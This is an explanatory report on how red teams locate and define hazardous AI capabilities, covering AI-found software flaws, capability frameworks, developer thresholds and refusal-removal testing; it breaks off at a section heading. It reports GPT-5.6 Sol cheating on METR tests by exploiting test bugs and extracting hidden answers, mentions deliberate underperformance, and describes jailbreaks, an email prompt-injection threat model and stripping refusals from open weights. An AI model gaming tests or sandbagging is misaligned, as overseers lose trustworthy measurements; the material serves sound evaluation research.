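# How red teams locate and define a model's hazardous capability

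## What are red teams looking for, and where could it be?

Red teaming means testing something by acting as its adversary. In artificial intelligence, the term covers attempts to make a system misbehave and attempts to bring out the most dangerous thing it can do. Testers call an ability a hazardous capability when it would let a particular kind of actor, or the system itself, cause serious harm. A common example is finding unknown flaws in widely used software, because the finder can report a flaw or use it to break in. After a red team sees a system do something like this, it has to work out where the ability came from. The trained network may be enough by itself, or the result may depend on the software around it, the person giving the instructions, or what the operator lets the system reach. The answer shapes the threat model, a stated account of who could cause which harm and by what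 steps, and therefore the choice of what to restrict.

### One flaw, several possible causes

In 2025, OpenAI's language model o3 found a previously unknown vulnerability (a flaw an attacker can exploit) in the kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. Heelan describes the discovery in *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899*. The flaw is in ksmbd, a part of the kernel that shares files over a network. Two connections can share a login session, and when one logs off, the kernel frees the memory that holds the user's record even if the other connection is still using it. An attacker who gets the timing right could corrupt the kernel's memory and perhaps run their own code there. Heelan writes that he needed only ordinary access to o3, with "no scaffolding, no agentic frameworks, no tool use".

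A model is only the trained network, which consists of its architecture and its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A scaffold, also called a harness, is software that calls a model repeatedly, splits up the work, feeds results back and checks them. A tool is a program or service that the model can call, such as a code runner or a search engine. A safeguard is any measure meant to stop harmful use, such as trained refusal, a filter or restricted access. An AI system is a model together with its prompts, scaffold, tools, stored data and safeguards.

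Heelan's description of his procedure suggests that the discovery also depended on his own work, although his claim makes it sound like the work of a bare model. He had already found flaws in ksmbd by hand, and he chose it as the target. He decided which functions o3 would see, told it which class of bug to look for, and briefly explained how ksmbd works and who might attack it. A script, which he calls his experiment harness, sent the same request 100 times. He then read the output, which by his estimate contained about fifty bad leads for every good one, and recognised that one report described a flaw he had not known about.

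His figures allow a rough separation of these causes. He began with a similar flaw that he had found himself, and gave o3 about 3,300 lines of code selected around it. The model found the flaw in 8 of 100 runs and wrongly declared the code clean in 66. Claude Sonnet 3.7, a model from the company Anthropic, found it in 3 of 100 runs, and the older Claude Sonnet 3.5 in none. Only the model changed here, so the spread is some evidence of a difference between models, although a gap between 8 and 3 in a hundred could easily be luck. Heelan then kept o3 and widened the material to about 12,000 lines. The known flaw now turned up in one run of 100. The model was the same, but a person had done less of the narrowing down. (It was in the output of these wider runs that he came across the new flaw.)

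Such results have since become much more serious. In July 2026 a security company used GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, a later OpenAI model, to find a way of running code on WordPress sites without logging in. Searchlight Cyber's *wp2shell* (2026) estimates that this took about $25 of computing and roughly ten hours. The low cost doesn't mean that anybody could have done it. CyberInsider reports that the researcher, Adam Kues, adapted a prompt written for several copies of the model working together on hard mathematical problems, and told the model not to use changelogs or patch comparisons from the internet. The second instruction matters because comparing an old version of a program with its repaired version makes a flaw much easier to find.

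Two flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs on nearly 70% of websites according to Sabin's *AI uncovers massive flaw in web's foundational code* (2026), came to light in October 2026. Calif, the small company that found them, used two models, GPT-5.6 Sol for the first findings and an unreleased OpenAI model for the exploit, the working method of attack. DT Next's *AI Discovered a Critical Security Flaw Underpinning Websites* adds that Calif belongs to a select group with early access to such models, and that another company, Wiz, found the same flaws independently. Calif's success therefore depended partly on access that most people do not have, and the discovery alone does not show how much the models added to what experts could do without them.

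At the other extreme, Otto (2026), a reporter with no coding experience, took six hours with two free AI models to find a critical flaw in a WordPress plugin that more than 40,000 sites use (*I’ve never hunted for a software vulnerability before*). A plugin may be a much easier target than the Linux kernel, so this doesn't show that expertise no longer matters. A system's deployment context is who uses it, for what, with which permissions and in what surroundings. Developers now vary this context on purpose. For example, OpenAI's cybersecurity programme has two access tiers, called Daybreak Red and Daybreak Blue (The Hacker News, 2026).

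### Two jobs under one name

The term "red team" comes from war games. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces it to a tabletop game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for its own forces and red for the enemy. In the 1980s the US National Security Agency set up red teams to look for weaknesses in classified computer systems. Their purpose in computer security has stayed much the same. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and Lucassen, 2025) describes a red team as one that simulates an adversary's attacks so that defenders can learn to counter them. The term is used more loosely in AI. In interviews for *Organization Matters* (2025), some practitioners at outside testing firms described red teaming as simulated attacks that expose technical risks, while a risk manager described something closer to content moderation done in advance.

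Most of this work comes down to either safeguard testing or capability evaluation, and the two call for opposite treatment of the safeguards.

In safeguard testing, the red team leaves the safeguards on and tries to get past them. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes this kind of work when it notes that AI red teams often search for inputs that induce undesirable behaviour. An input that gets round a model's trained refusals is called a jailbreak. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites a competition of this kind that identified over 60,000 exploits against the guardrails of 19 AI systems in commercial use. That result is strong evidence about guardrails, but it provides little evidence about how much damage anyone could do once past them.

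In capability evaluation, the red team wants to know what the system can do, and refusals get in the way. Testers therefore weaken or remove the safeguards and try to get the model's best possible performance, which is called elicitation. For example, OpenAI attributes the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to several of its own models, which it was testing on a cybersecurity benchmark with their refusals reduced. *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* (2023), a plan of work from Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, places the assessment of dangerous capabilities under system evaluations and red teaming against jailbreaks and misuse under security.

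Confusing a test of safeguards with a test of capability leads to mistakes in both directions. A tester who sees a system refuse has not learned whether it could have done the task. When a jailbreak yields alarming instructions, the safeguard has failed, but nobody has yet shown that the instructions work or that the reader could follow them. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) criticizes current exercises for stopping as soon as harmful content appears, and reports for rarely comparing the result with what a motivated person could do with an ordinary web search. The missing measurement is uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with the AI system than with the other means they have. Majumdar and colleagues have a different objection, that red teams concentrate on the model and neglect the users and surroundings in which flaws take effect.

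### Absolute, contextual and reachable capabilities

*A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing* (Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues, Apollo Research, November 2023) provides a vocabulary for these surroundings. It works backwards from the effects an AI system has on the world. Those effects come from the system's behaviour, which depends on what the system is able and inclined to do and on its affordances. Affordances are the resources and opportunities it has for affecting the world, such as an internet connection. What the system is able and inclined to do depends on its internal mechanism, which comes from learning, and learning depends on computing power and training data. An auditor can check something at each step.

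What a system can do depends on its affordances, so Sharkey and colleagues define three sets of capabilities. Their definitions are in words, but this report uses symbols to show how the sets relate. Let B(A) be the set of behaviours that a system could show with affordances A, and let A₀ be the affordances it has now.

- Its contextual capabilities are B(A₀), what it could do right now.
- Its reachable capabilities are everything in B(A) for A₀ and for any further affordances that the system could eventually obtain from where it stands.
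- Its absolute capabilities are everything in B(A) for any affordances at all, whether or not it could ever get them.

Each set contains the one before it. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of a trained chatbot saved in cold storage and not loaded onto a running computer. It has the absolute capability to chat, but not the contextual or reachable capability, because it cannot load itself. Their example of a reachable capability is a model such as GPT-4 adding two six-digit numbers. It may be unable to do this alone, but if it can browse the web, it can get the sum from a calculator page.

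A more worrying example is a dangerous system whose only contact with the outside world is a terminal through which researchers talk to it. Its contextual capabilities are small. But if it could persuade the researchers to connect it to the internet, its reachable capabilities would be very large, and a test of only what it can do through the terminal would miss them. The distinction also applies to training. While a network is learning from a fixed collection of text, it can only output predictions for the current batch of data, but its absolute capabilities may be growing.

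These definitions make an ability hard to locate in two ways. First, the tester has to decide how many steps separate "available now" from "obtainable". In the calculator example, the system already has web browsing but must first obtain the calculator, although both are a few clicks away. The second, larger problem is that absolute capability allows "any affordances at all", so six-digit addition is among GPT-4's absolute capabilities even though the calculator does the adding. Likewise, a model that can start a program would have the absolute capability to break into a computer, provided that someone gives it a program that does the breaking in. Absolute capability is therefore much broader than what the network can do by itself, and a tester interested in the network has to ask a narrower question.

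### Capability and propensity

Capability is what a system can do under stated conditions, whether or not it usually does so. Propensity is how readily the system does it. In Sharkey and colleagues' example, GPT-3.5 usually declined requests for harmful content, but a jailbreak showed that it had been able to produce such content all along. Both need testing because, as the Singapore Consensus argues, capabilities show what harm is possible and propensities help show how likely it is.

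Capabilities and propensities require different evidence. One success in any setting is enough to prove a capability. To establish a propensity, a tester has to sample the settings in which people will use the system, because there are far too many to try them all. Proving that a capability is absent is harder still. Sharkey and colleagues warn that behavioural tests can show that a system can do something but can never conclusively show that it cannot. For example, if Heelan had stopped his experiment after ten runs, he could easily have concluded that o3 could not find his first flaw.

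A change in propensity can also look like a change in capability. Help Net Security's *GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses security researchers’ requests far less often* (2026) covers a variant of GPT-5.6 that OpenAI says its researchers used to find two previously unknown flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The variant may be better at finding flaws than other versions of GPT-5.6, or it may just refuse less often, and the discovery alone is consistent with either explanation.

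### Where does the system end?

The framework is least settled on scaffolding. Sharkey and colleagues first list it among the parameters of the system, along with system prompts (standing instructions that come before whatever the user types) and retrieval databases (stored documents that the system can look up). Under this classification, a new scaffold makes a different system with different absolute capabilities. Later they list scaffolding among the things that determine a system's affordances, which makes it part of the system's surroundings. Adding a scaffold then leaves absolute capabilities unchanged, because in this framework more affordances never change them.

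They propose to resolve this by saying that the scaffolding program affects the affordances, while the prompts inside it shape the capabilities. This distinction is hard to maintain. In Tree of Thought, one of their own examples, one copy of a model suggests several next steps towards an answer and another copy judges them, so that the search continues only from the promising ones. The program passes text from one copy to the other, and the prompts tell each copy what to do with it. The method needs both, so it makes little sense to credit the gain to just one of them.

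It can also be unclear whether a document belongs to the system or to its environment. Sharkey and colleagues point out that a model with no skill in cyberattacks may acquire some if the operator puts the manual for an attack program into its system prompt. The manual is then part of the system, but it would be part of the environment if the model found it on the web. People are also difficult to place, because the list of interfaces that supply affordances includes monitors "and the people looking at them".

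This has little effect on the framework's main recommendation, since Sharkey and colleagues want a new audit in either case, but it matters a good deal for claims about where a capability is located. Two testers can run the same experiment, agree on every number, and still disagree about whether the scaffold revealed an ability the model already had or added a new one. A dispute of this sort arose in 2026 over the bug-finding of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model. Heelan's "no scaffolding" can be disputed in the same way, because he divided up the code by hand, a task that software would have done in another set-up.

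The boundary is thus a choice, and a tester should state it before reporting a result. With the terms as defined here, a red team has four places to look:

- **The model**, and behind it the stage of training that produced the ability. Developers first train a network on large amounts of data, which gives a pretrained model, and then train it further for particular skills and manners.
- **The scaffold and tools**, including the prompts that the scaffold sends and any program that does part of the work.
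- **The user**, who picks the target, frames the request and can tell a real finding from a false one.
- **The system's access**: internet connections, passwords, source code, and anything further it could obtain with these.

The list leaves out safeguards because they hold an ability back rather than supply it. The effects of the four items on it can't be expected to simply add up. o3 succeeded in 8 runs out of 100 on the code Heelan had narrowed, up from 1, but Claude Sonnet 3.5 still found nothing in the same narrowed code. The expert's help mattered only when the model could use it, so there is no single figure for the expert's contribution.

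## How is a hazardous capability defined for testing?

Even when a capability is defined as what a system can do under stated conditions, testers have to decide before the test what counts as having it. Otherwise, they can read almost any result either way. For example, o3 missed Heelan's known flaw in 92 of 100 runs, and people could reasonably disagree about whether it can find the flaw. They could also disagree about whether a success would count if the model had seen the answer in training or if a tool had found the flaw.

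### Succeeding when it tries

An old idea in philosophy is that people can do whatever they would do if they tried. Harding and Sharadin's *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (2024) adapts this idea to machine learning. Under their conditional analysis, a model can do X if it would reliably succeed at X when it "tried". By "model" they mean the network alone, and using "tried" does not commit them to the view that models have intentions.

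The condition about trying excludes accidental successes. Harding and Sharadin think that most people in the field use a simpler definition, under which a model can do X if it reliably does X under some conditions. By that definition, a chatbot can add 23 and 34 if it gives the right answer only because a user told it to answer 57 to whatever comes next. Memorisation causes the same problem in real tests. Harding and Sharadin cite work by Kıcıman and colleagues, who found that GPT-4 had largely memorised a standard set of questions about cause and effect, so a high score on those questions was poor evidence that it could reason about causes.

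To apply the definition, a tester decides what counts as doing X by choosing a set of problems and a rule for marking them. The tester also chooses background conditions, such as the wording of the prompt, the randomness of the model's output and the tools available. The model can do X if, under at least one set of background conditions, its output reliably succeeds at X across the problems when the best explanation of the output is that it was directed at X.

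Harding and Sharadin offer a behavioural test for whether an output was directed at X. The tester makes small changes to the input and checks whether the output changes when the difference matters to X and stays the same when it doesn't. If X is addition, replacing 23 with 24 should change the answer, but replacing the plus sign with the word "plus" should not. The chatbot instructed to answer 57 fails because it still answers 57 when the numbers change.

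A red team could use the same test on bug-finding. It would give the model one version of the code with the flaw repaired and another with the flaw intact but some variables renamed. A model that is looking for flaws should report this one only in the second version. If it also reports the flaw in the repaired code, it may be repeating something from its training data or guessing at a common kind of bug. The test is cruder here than for addition because a model like o3 gives different outputs from run to run even on identical input, so the team would have to compare how often the model reports the flaw in each version. Harding and Sharadin acknowledge other limits. In translation, for example, any change to the input may matter, and nobody knows how much rewording it takes to rule out memorisation. They also accept that no behavioural test can separate two abilities that always produce the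 same behaviour, so testers may sometimes have to look inside the model.

Harding and Sharadin set no numerical threshold for "reliably". Some reliability is necessary, because a program that picks words at random would eventually produce a working exploit, and nobody would say it can write one. How much depends on the capability. For some harmful capabilities, such as producing hate speech, they note that a single situation in which the model does it may be cause for concern.

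Harding and Sharadin's procedure is to run many problems under several sets of conditions, discard the outputs that were not attempts, and check whether the model reliably succeeds on the rest under at least one set of conditions. Suppose a model refuses 90 of 100 requests for an exploit and writes a working one in 9 of the other 10. Its ordinary score is 9%, but its success rate when it tries is 90%. The higher figure is the better guide to capability, since an attacker may find a way around the refusals. But ten attempts are weak evidence, and the model may have attempted only the ten easiest requests. Harding and Sharadin advise caution when a model tries only on a very narrow range of problems.

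Harding and Sharadin argue that the usual refusal training mostly changes whether the model tries to do something harmful, and has little effect on its chance of success when it does try. A filter that blocked every harmful output would remove the ability from the deployed system but not from the model, just as wrapping one vase in bubble wrap leaves people as able as before to break vases in general. Refusal training that worked perfectly is a harder case for them. A model that would never try, whatever the prompt, seems to have lost the ability, but it might still succeed if it did try. They suggest that an amended definition could count only actions that the model has some real probability of taking.

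### When a tool does part of the work

Harding and Sharadin treat tools as background conditions. Their definition requires only that the model succeed under at least one set of conditions, so a model counts as capable of anything it can do with some tool. The same is true of Sharkey and colleagues' absolute capabilities.

The condition about trying excludes rigged setups, such as a prompt that contains the answer, but it does not solve the problem. In the earlier example, the model has a program that does the breaking in for it. The model changes its command when the tester names a different server, but not when the tester only rewords the request. The break-in therefore counts as the model's own attempt, although the people who wrote the program did the hard part.

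Harding and Sharadin treat elaborate scaffolds differently, suggesting that software which chains model calls in complex ways in effect makes a new model. They also suggest that a feature belongs to the model to the extent that every evaluation holds it fixed. An odd consequence is that a scaffold counts as part of the model if every team tests with it, but stops counting once somebody tries another. Harding and Sharadin acknowledge this, and regard the boundary as largely a convention that evaluators should choose for its usefulness. They leave the user's contribution for another paper, but note that inexperienced programmers might be able to create malware using a model that cannot create it alone.

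*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) builds on this analysis with a more practical approach, which separates a system's identity from its operational context. Identity covers the name and version, the architecture and parameters, and whether further training has altered the model. Operational context covers the access method, settings, tools and computing budget. Recording these separately lets another team change the tools while keeping the same model, or the reverse, though it doesn't establish whether the identity or the context was responsible for a result.

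### Turning a worry into a test

Under the conditional analysis, a tester still has to choose X, and a threat model guides the choice. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, compares this to testing a bank vault. A bank that fears burglars gives its red team lockpicks and rope. If it is more afraid that somebody will talk an employee into opening the vault, it gives the team personnel files instead, and lockpicks would only arouse suspicion. A vault could easily pass one test and fail the other.

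CSET's threat models for AI describe the system and its privileges, the people involved, the vulnerability and the harm that could follow. One example is an office assistant that can read and send a company's email. An attacker hides instructions in a message, and the assistant follows them and leaks private data. This description limits which tests are fair and defines which outputs count as harmful, but it also leaves out other risks. CSET points out that a tool for testing this leak would not fully represent the risk that the same assistant destroys digital infrastructure on its own while working for a harmless user.

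CSET's examples do not specify how often an attack must work, or what the attacker could do without the system. Both can decide the verdict, as Heelan's figures show. Suppose that a red team wants to know whether o3 could help somebody find flaws in the Linux kernel, and makes five choices:

- Actor: one skilled researcher who can tell a correct report from a false one.
- Task: produce a correct report of the flaw that Heelan already knew about, without writing an exploit.
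- Resources: ordinary access to o3, 100 runs, and the roughly 3,300 lines of code that Heelan selected around the flaw.
- Required reliability: at least a 90% chance of one correct report in the 100 runs.
- Baseline: the older Claude Sonnet 3.5, with the same code and the same number of runs.

If runs are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n runs is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 0.08 and n = 100, this is more than 99.9%, so by this definition o3 has the capability. Claude Sonnet 3.5 found nothing in its 100 runs.

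Now change only the resources, and give o3 the 12,000 lines of code from Heelan's wider experiment. It found the known flaw in one run of 100 there, so p is about 0.01 and the chance of at least one success falls to about 63%. That is below 90%, and the verdict becomes that o3 lacks the capability. (One success is little to go on, and the true figure could be on either side of the line.)

A different baseline or a stricter reliability requirement would also reverse the original verdict. Heelan had already found this flaw by hand, so the runs show no gain over a skilled researcher without AI. An attacker with nobody to sift the reports might need most single runs to be correct, and 8% of o3's were. These verdicts are all correct because they concern different threats, and the claim that o3 can find kernel flaws doesn't specify a threat.

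### How the scoring changes the result

The definition also includes the rule for scoring outputs. Harding and Sharadin quote a study of jailbreaks in which Zou and colleagues counted a test as successful if the model made a reasonable attempt at the harmful task. This rule is sensible for testing refusals, but it measures how often the model tries, so incorrect bomb-making instructions would count as a success. It also matters who does the scoring. CSET surveyed red-teaming resources and found that over half of the evaluation tools used AI models as judges, but found nothing in the documentation about how reliable those judgments were.

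A test of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 shows how much can depend on the rule. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tried to measure the model's 50% time horizon. This is the length of task, in the time a human would need, that a model completes half the time. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol packed exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal information about hidden tests, and in another it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same type of scaffold. Its estimate depended on what it did with those attempts:

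| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | not given |

METR considers none of these a robust measurement, partly because it has few long tasks. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*, only five of the 228 tasks in METR's collection take 16 hours or more. The choice of rule also changes how the model ranks. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* puts the 11.3-hour figure roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, whereas 270 hours would be far ahead of both.

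Discarding the cheating is close to what Harding and Sharadin recommend, if a model that cheats is not attempting the task as set. But it left METR with no data for several informative long tasks, which explains the very wide interval. Counting the cheating as success gives a number that is hard to interpret, because the human time for a task is the time it takes to solve it properly, which the model did not do. For a threat model in which a system gets past restrictions, however, the cheating would itself be evidence of the capability being tested. METR also believes that the prompts in its scaffold and the exact wording of its tasks can influence how often a model cheats, so neither rule measures the network alone.

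METR therefore relied instead on benchmark scores that OpenAI shared and on the long-term trend. From these, it judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading models at software and research tasks, and it concluded that the model did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. OpenAI had the right to review and approve METR's post, but METR reports that the review did not change its conclusions.

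### Thresholds in developers' own words

The threshold that METR used comes from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which sets two levels of capability in each of three fields. High means that a capability significantly increases existing routes to severe harm. Critical means that it presents a meaningful risk of a new kind of threat. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. In cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry, the conditions are roughly these:

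| Threshold | Condition | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity, High | The model removes bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations, including by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws | The system, through its effect on attacks |
| Cybersecurity, Critical | A "tool-augmented model" develops working exploits for unknown flaws of all severity levels in many hardened critical systems without human intervention, or a model devises and carries out new attack strategies against hardened targets from a high-level goal | The system |
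| Biology and chemistry, High | The model gives novices meaningful help, beyond what tools from 2021 offered, that enables them to create known threats | Help given to a person |
| Biology and chemistry, Critical | The model enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the full cycle of making a biological threat without human intervention when connected to tools and equipment | Help given to a person, or the system |

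None of these thresholds describes the network alone, although most of them have "the model" as their subject. Anthropic's CB-1 and CB-2 thresholds also concern help given to people, in this case with chemical and biological weapons, and CB-2 covers novel ones. OpenAI's tests also measure more than the network alone. They use the best scaffolds available and a version of the model that hardly ever refuses, and OpenAI treats the result as a lower bound on what might emerge in use.

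OpenAI's wording for the Critical cyber level has varied. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, August 2026) explains why the company could not rule out that Astra, then an upcoming model, had reached the threshold. It drops the words "tool-augmented" and describes what "a model" can do, so a reader could easily think the capability is in the network itself. In September, OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the threshold. The company's *Path to Astra* explains this as meaning that the model can find and exploit unknown flaws across many well-protected systems "with the right tools and access". This wording makes the capability depend on tools and access, but doesn't specify which ones are right.

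These levels are still in use, although *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI was revising the framework. In November, OpenAI rated another model, GPT-6 Cyber, as Critical, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. OpenAI's evidence of the model's strength includes 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser and working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel. These figures alone don't show that the model can work without human intervention, which the first half of the Critical threshold requires, because OpenAI's researchers used the model to find the Firefox flaws and the model "helped" to develop the Linux exploits.

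The High threshold for biology is the most complete of the four, judged by the five choices in the kernel example. It has an actor, a task and a baseline, and OpenAI defines a novice as anyone with a basic relevant technical background. But it has no figure for how much help is "meaningful", how long the novice has, or how often they must succeed. Testing it directly also requires human participants, and Carro and colleagues exclude such studies from their definition of capability evaluation.

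OpenAI's High threshold for cybersecurity does not specify an actor, and it only implies a baseline by referring to existing bottlenecks. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum post, criticizes the threshold as vague and objects that it requires "automating". AI could greatly strengthen human attackers before it automates their work, and the threshold might not cover this. This objection may read the threshold too strictly, since OpenAI's wording is that the model removes bottlenecks "including by" automation, which leaves room for other ways, although automation is the only one mentioned. OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* describes the risk of cyberattacks partly in terms of lower barriers to entry for malicious actors. A test of unaided automation could miss this kind of help to attackers.

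### The missing causal steps

A threshold is useful only if there is good reason to think crossing it makes severe harm more likely. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, argue that developers should base thresholds on risk modelling, which traces how a risk turns into harm. A developer would state the greatest risk it will accept, choose a measurable sign that the risk is growing, and show why a given safeguard keeps the remaining risk below that limit.

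Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and companies often described their thresholds with words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without giving a measurable condition. Stelling and colleagues argue that without a defined risk tolerance and measurable conditions, companies may be unable to show that their thresholds are set at the right level. They concede that low scores may be natural in such a young field, and that written commitments may not reflect what companies do.

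The closest thing to a reply is OpenAI's framework, which predates the criticism. OpenAI tracks a field only if it can identify a causal pathway to severe harm, and an internal safety group reviews and approves the threat model for each field. Before release, the company also maps each way the harm could occur to particular safeguards. This is a fair answer to the suggestion that no causal reasoning exists, but outsiders still cannot check most of that reasoning. For biology, the framework lists the five stages of creating a threat that OpenAI tests: ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. For cybersecurity, it describes the harm briefly and lists no stages, so an outside red team has to work out which steps of an attack a system would need to automate to count as High.

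## How do testers find out what the model itself can do?

If a model passes a test, it had the ability in that set-up, but a failure may only mean that the testers did not get the model's best performance. They can test a version that doesn't refuse in case the model refused, write better prompts in case it misread the request, repeat the attempt many times in case it was unlucky, allow more computing in case it ran out of time, and train it further in case it had never practised that kind of task. If the model still fails after all this, it probably lacks the ability.

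A success also needs checking. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test called ExploitBench, in which a model has to turn known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working exploits. In one task, Astra received the description and repair of a flaw from 2023 and failed to exploit it. It then recalled a different flaw, from 2024, and used that one to run its own code. So Astra could break into that version of the engine, but this is poor evidence that it could have developed an exploit from the flaw in front of it. Astra got full marks on ExploitBench even at the lowest effort setting, and OpenAI believes that exposure to old flaws may have inflated the result. (It also ran a version with flaws disclosed after Astra's knowledge ends.)

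### Testing a version that does not refuse

Refusal is the most obvious reason for a misleading failure. To rule it out, developers make a "helpful-only" version of the model, which answers requests that the public version would decline, and they switch off the filters around it. Outsiders can do something similar with an open-weight model by downloading its weights and retraining it.

Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, measured how much difference this makes. They work at the research organisation FAR.AI, and they tested models from Meta's Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 families before and after removing the refusals. Their measure of knowledge was accuracy on harmless multiple-choice questions that serve as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Separately, they sent the models openly harmful requests, 283 of them about biological weapons, and another model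 judged how often the replies complied. They multiplied accuracy by compliance to estimate what they call effective dangerous capabilities. These are the biology results for three Llama models, before and after a small amount of further training to remove refusals:

| Model size (parameters) | Accuracy | Compliance | Accuracy × compliance | Quality of answers to harmless trivia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
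| 1 billion | 0.57 → 0.57 | 0.02 → 0.58 | 0.01 → 0.33 | 0.80 → 0.58 |
| 8 billion | 0.73 → 0.73 | 0.00 → 0.73 | 0.00 → 0.53 | 0.93 → 0.70 |
| 405 billion | 0.85 → 0.85 | 0.03 → 0.80 | 0.03 → 0.68 | 0.97 → 0.92 |

Dombrowski and colleagues conclude that Meta's safety training mostly reduces compliance and leaves the dangerous capability intact. Their scoring takes whichever of the four answer letters the model rates as most probable, even when its most likely reply is a refusal, so refusals could not have lowered accuracy much. The unchanged accuracy does still show that the further training taught the models almost nothing about the subject and did not erase what they knew. A tester needs to know this before using the altered model as a stand-in for the original.

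The product in the fourth column is a rougher measure. It assumes that a model answers harmful questions as accurately as harmless ones, and Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that the product may be too high if that assumption is wrong.

The last column shows that the 8-billion-parameter model answered trivia questions noticeably worse after the further training, so if this version failed at a long and difficult task, the training might be the cause. Dombrowski and colleagues also tried editing the weights directly, without any training. This raised the same model's compliance to 98% and left the quality of its trivia answers at 0.92. It makes sense to test some ordinary skill before and after removing refusals, and to distrust a failure if that skill has declined.

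Refusals can also disappear by accident. When Dombrowski and colleagues trained the largest Llama model on 1,000 examples with harmless answers, its compliance with the biology requests rose from 3% to 77%. Some models had few refusals to remove. The smallest Qwen model complied with 74% of these requests as released, and with 51% after training intended to remove its refusals.

### Scoring the refusals

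Developers don't always test a helpful-only version. For four tests of practical laboratory knowledge, OpenAI reports Astra's scores with refusals included, then adjusts them by counting every refusal as correct. On 60 multiple-choice questions about creating biological threats, Astra scored 63.33% before the adjustment and 90% after it. OpenAI's indicative threshold, taken from experts' most common answers, is 80%, so Astra exceeds it only when refusals count as correct.

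The 90% is an upper bound, because Astra might well have got some of the refused questions wrong. In its own tests of Astra, SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, leaves refused questions out. If those questions originally earned no credit, this rule would give a score of 63.33 ÷ (100 − 26.67), or about 86%. Like Harding and Sharadin's rule of scoring only real attempts, it can overstate the ability of a model that refuses the harder questions. Both adjustments put Astra above the threshold. On another test, on finding the mistake in a published laboratory procedure, even counting refusals as correct only raised the score from 41% to 45%, below the threshold of 54%.

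Under OpenAI's rule, a model that refuses more can get a higher adjusted score without having more knowledge. OpenAI found that Astra refused notably more often than earlier models on some of these tests, and it attributes most of the very large jumps in reported scores to safety training.

A helpful-only version avoids this problem. OpenAI used one for its tests of advanced biological design, many parts of which it trains its models to refuse. The results for three of them were as follows:

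| Task | Astra | Helpful-only version | Indicative threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict how changes to a human protein affect its function | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| Rank how well bat coronaviruses enter cells | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Predict mutations in a virus that infects bacteria (lower is better) | 13.13 | 12.58 | 9.40 |

Both versions fall well short of every threshold, so refusal probably doesn't explain Astra's low scores. The thresholds are less certain, because OpenAI calls them preliminary and set them partly through a survey of 14 outside experts.

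Anthropic also tests more than one version of a model. Its system card for Claude Opus 5, a model released in July 2026, describes a test of whether the model could run a harmful influence campaign. The fully trained model refused, which left its ability unknown. The helpful-only version complied but performed well below what an autonomous campaign would require.

A model may refuse a task without plainly saying no. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger thezvi quotes Anthropic on how it looked for such refusals in an earlier model. Anthropic randomly sampled 1,000 transcripts from its dangerous-capability tests of two partly trained versions, the final model and a helpful-only version. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then graded the transcripts for signs of refusal or low helpfulness. A model could also underperform on purpose, and OpenAI thinks it probably couldn't catch this reliably.

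### Better prompts and worked examples

A model that tries to complete a task may still fail because it misinterprets the task or the expected answer format. Testers can rewrite the instructions, ask the model to work in steps, or include a few solved examples. If the score then rises, the original prompt was at least partly responsible for the earlier failure.

A prompt can supply part of the solution, which makes it hard to tell what the model itself can do. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) tested gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI, in five simulated computer networks. The model had to find its way through each network by combining several weaknesses. Neither gpt-oss nor o3 solved any of the five without hints. A success with hints would show that a model can carry out some of the steps, but the person who wrote the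 hints may have supplied the plan, which could be the hardest part.

No sharp line separates helping a model understand a task from helping it do the task. Explaining how to submit an answer clearly helps only with understanding. Heelan's prompt to o3 also named the class of bug to look for, which narrowed the search. Testers can judge a hint by giving it to a much weaker model. If that model also succeeds, the hint probably accounts for most of the success. Worked examples should come from problems unlike the test problem, or the model may only need to copy the method.

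### Repeated sampling

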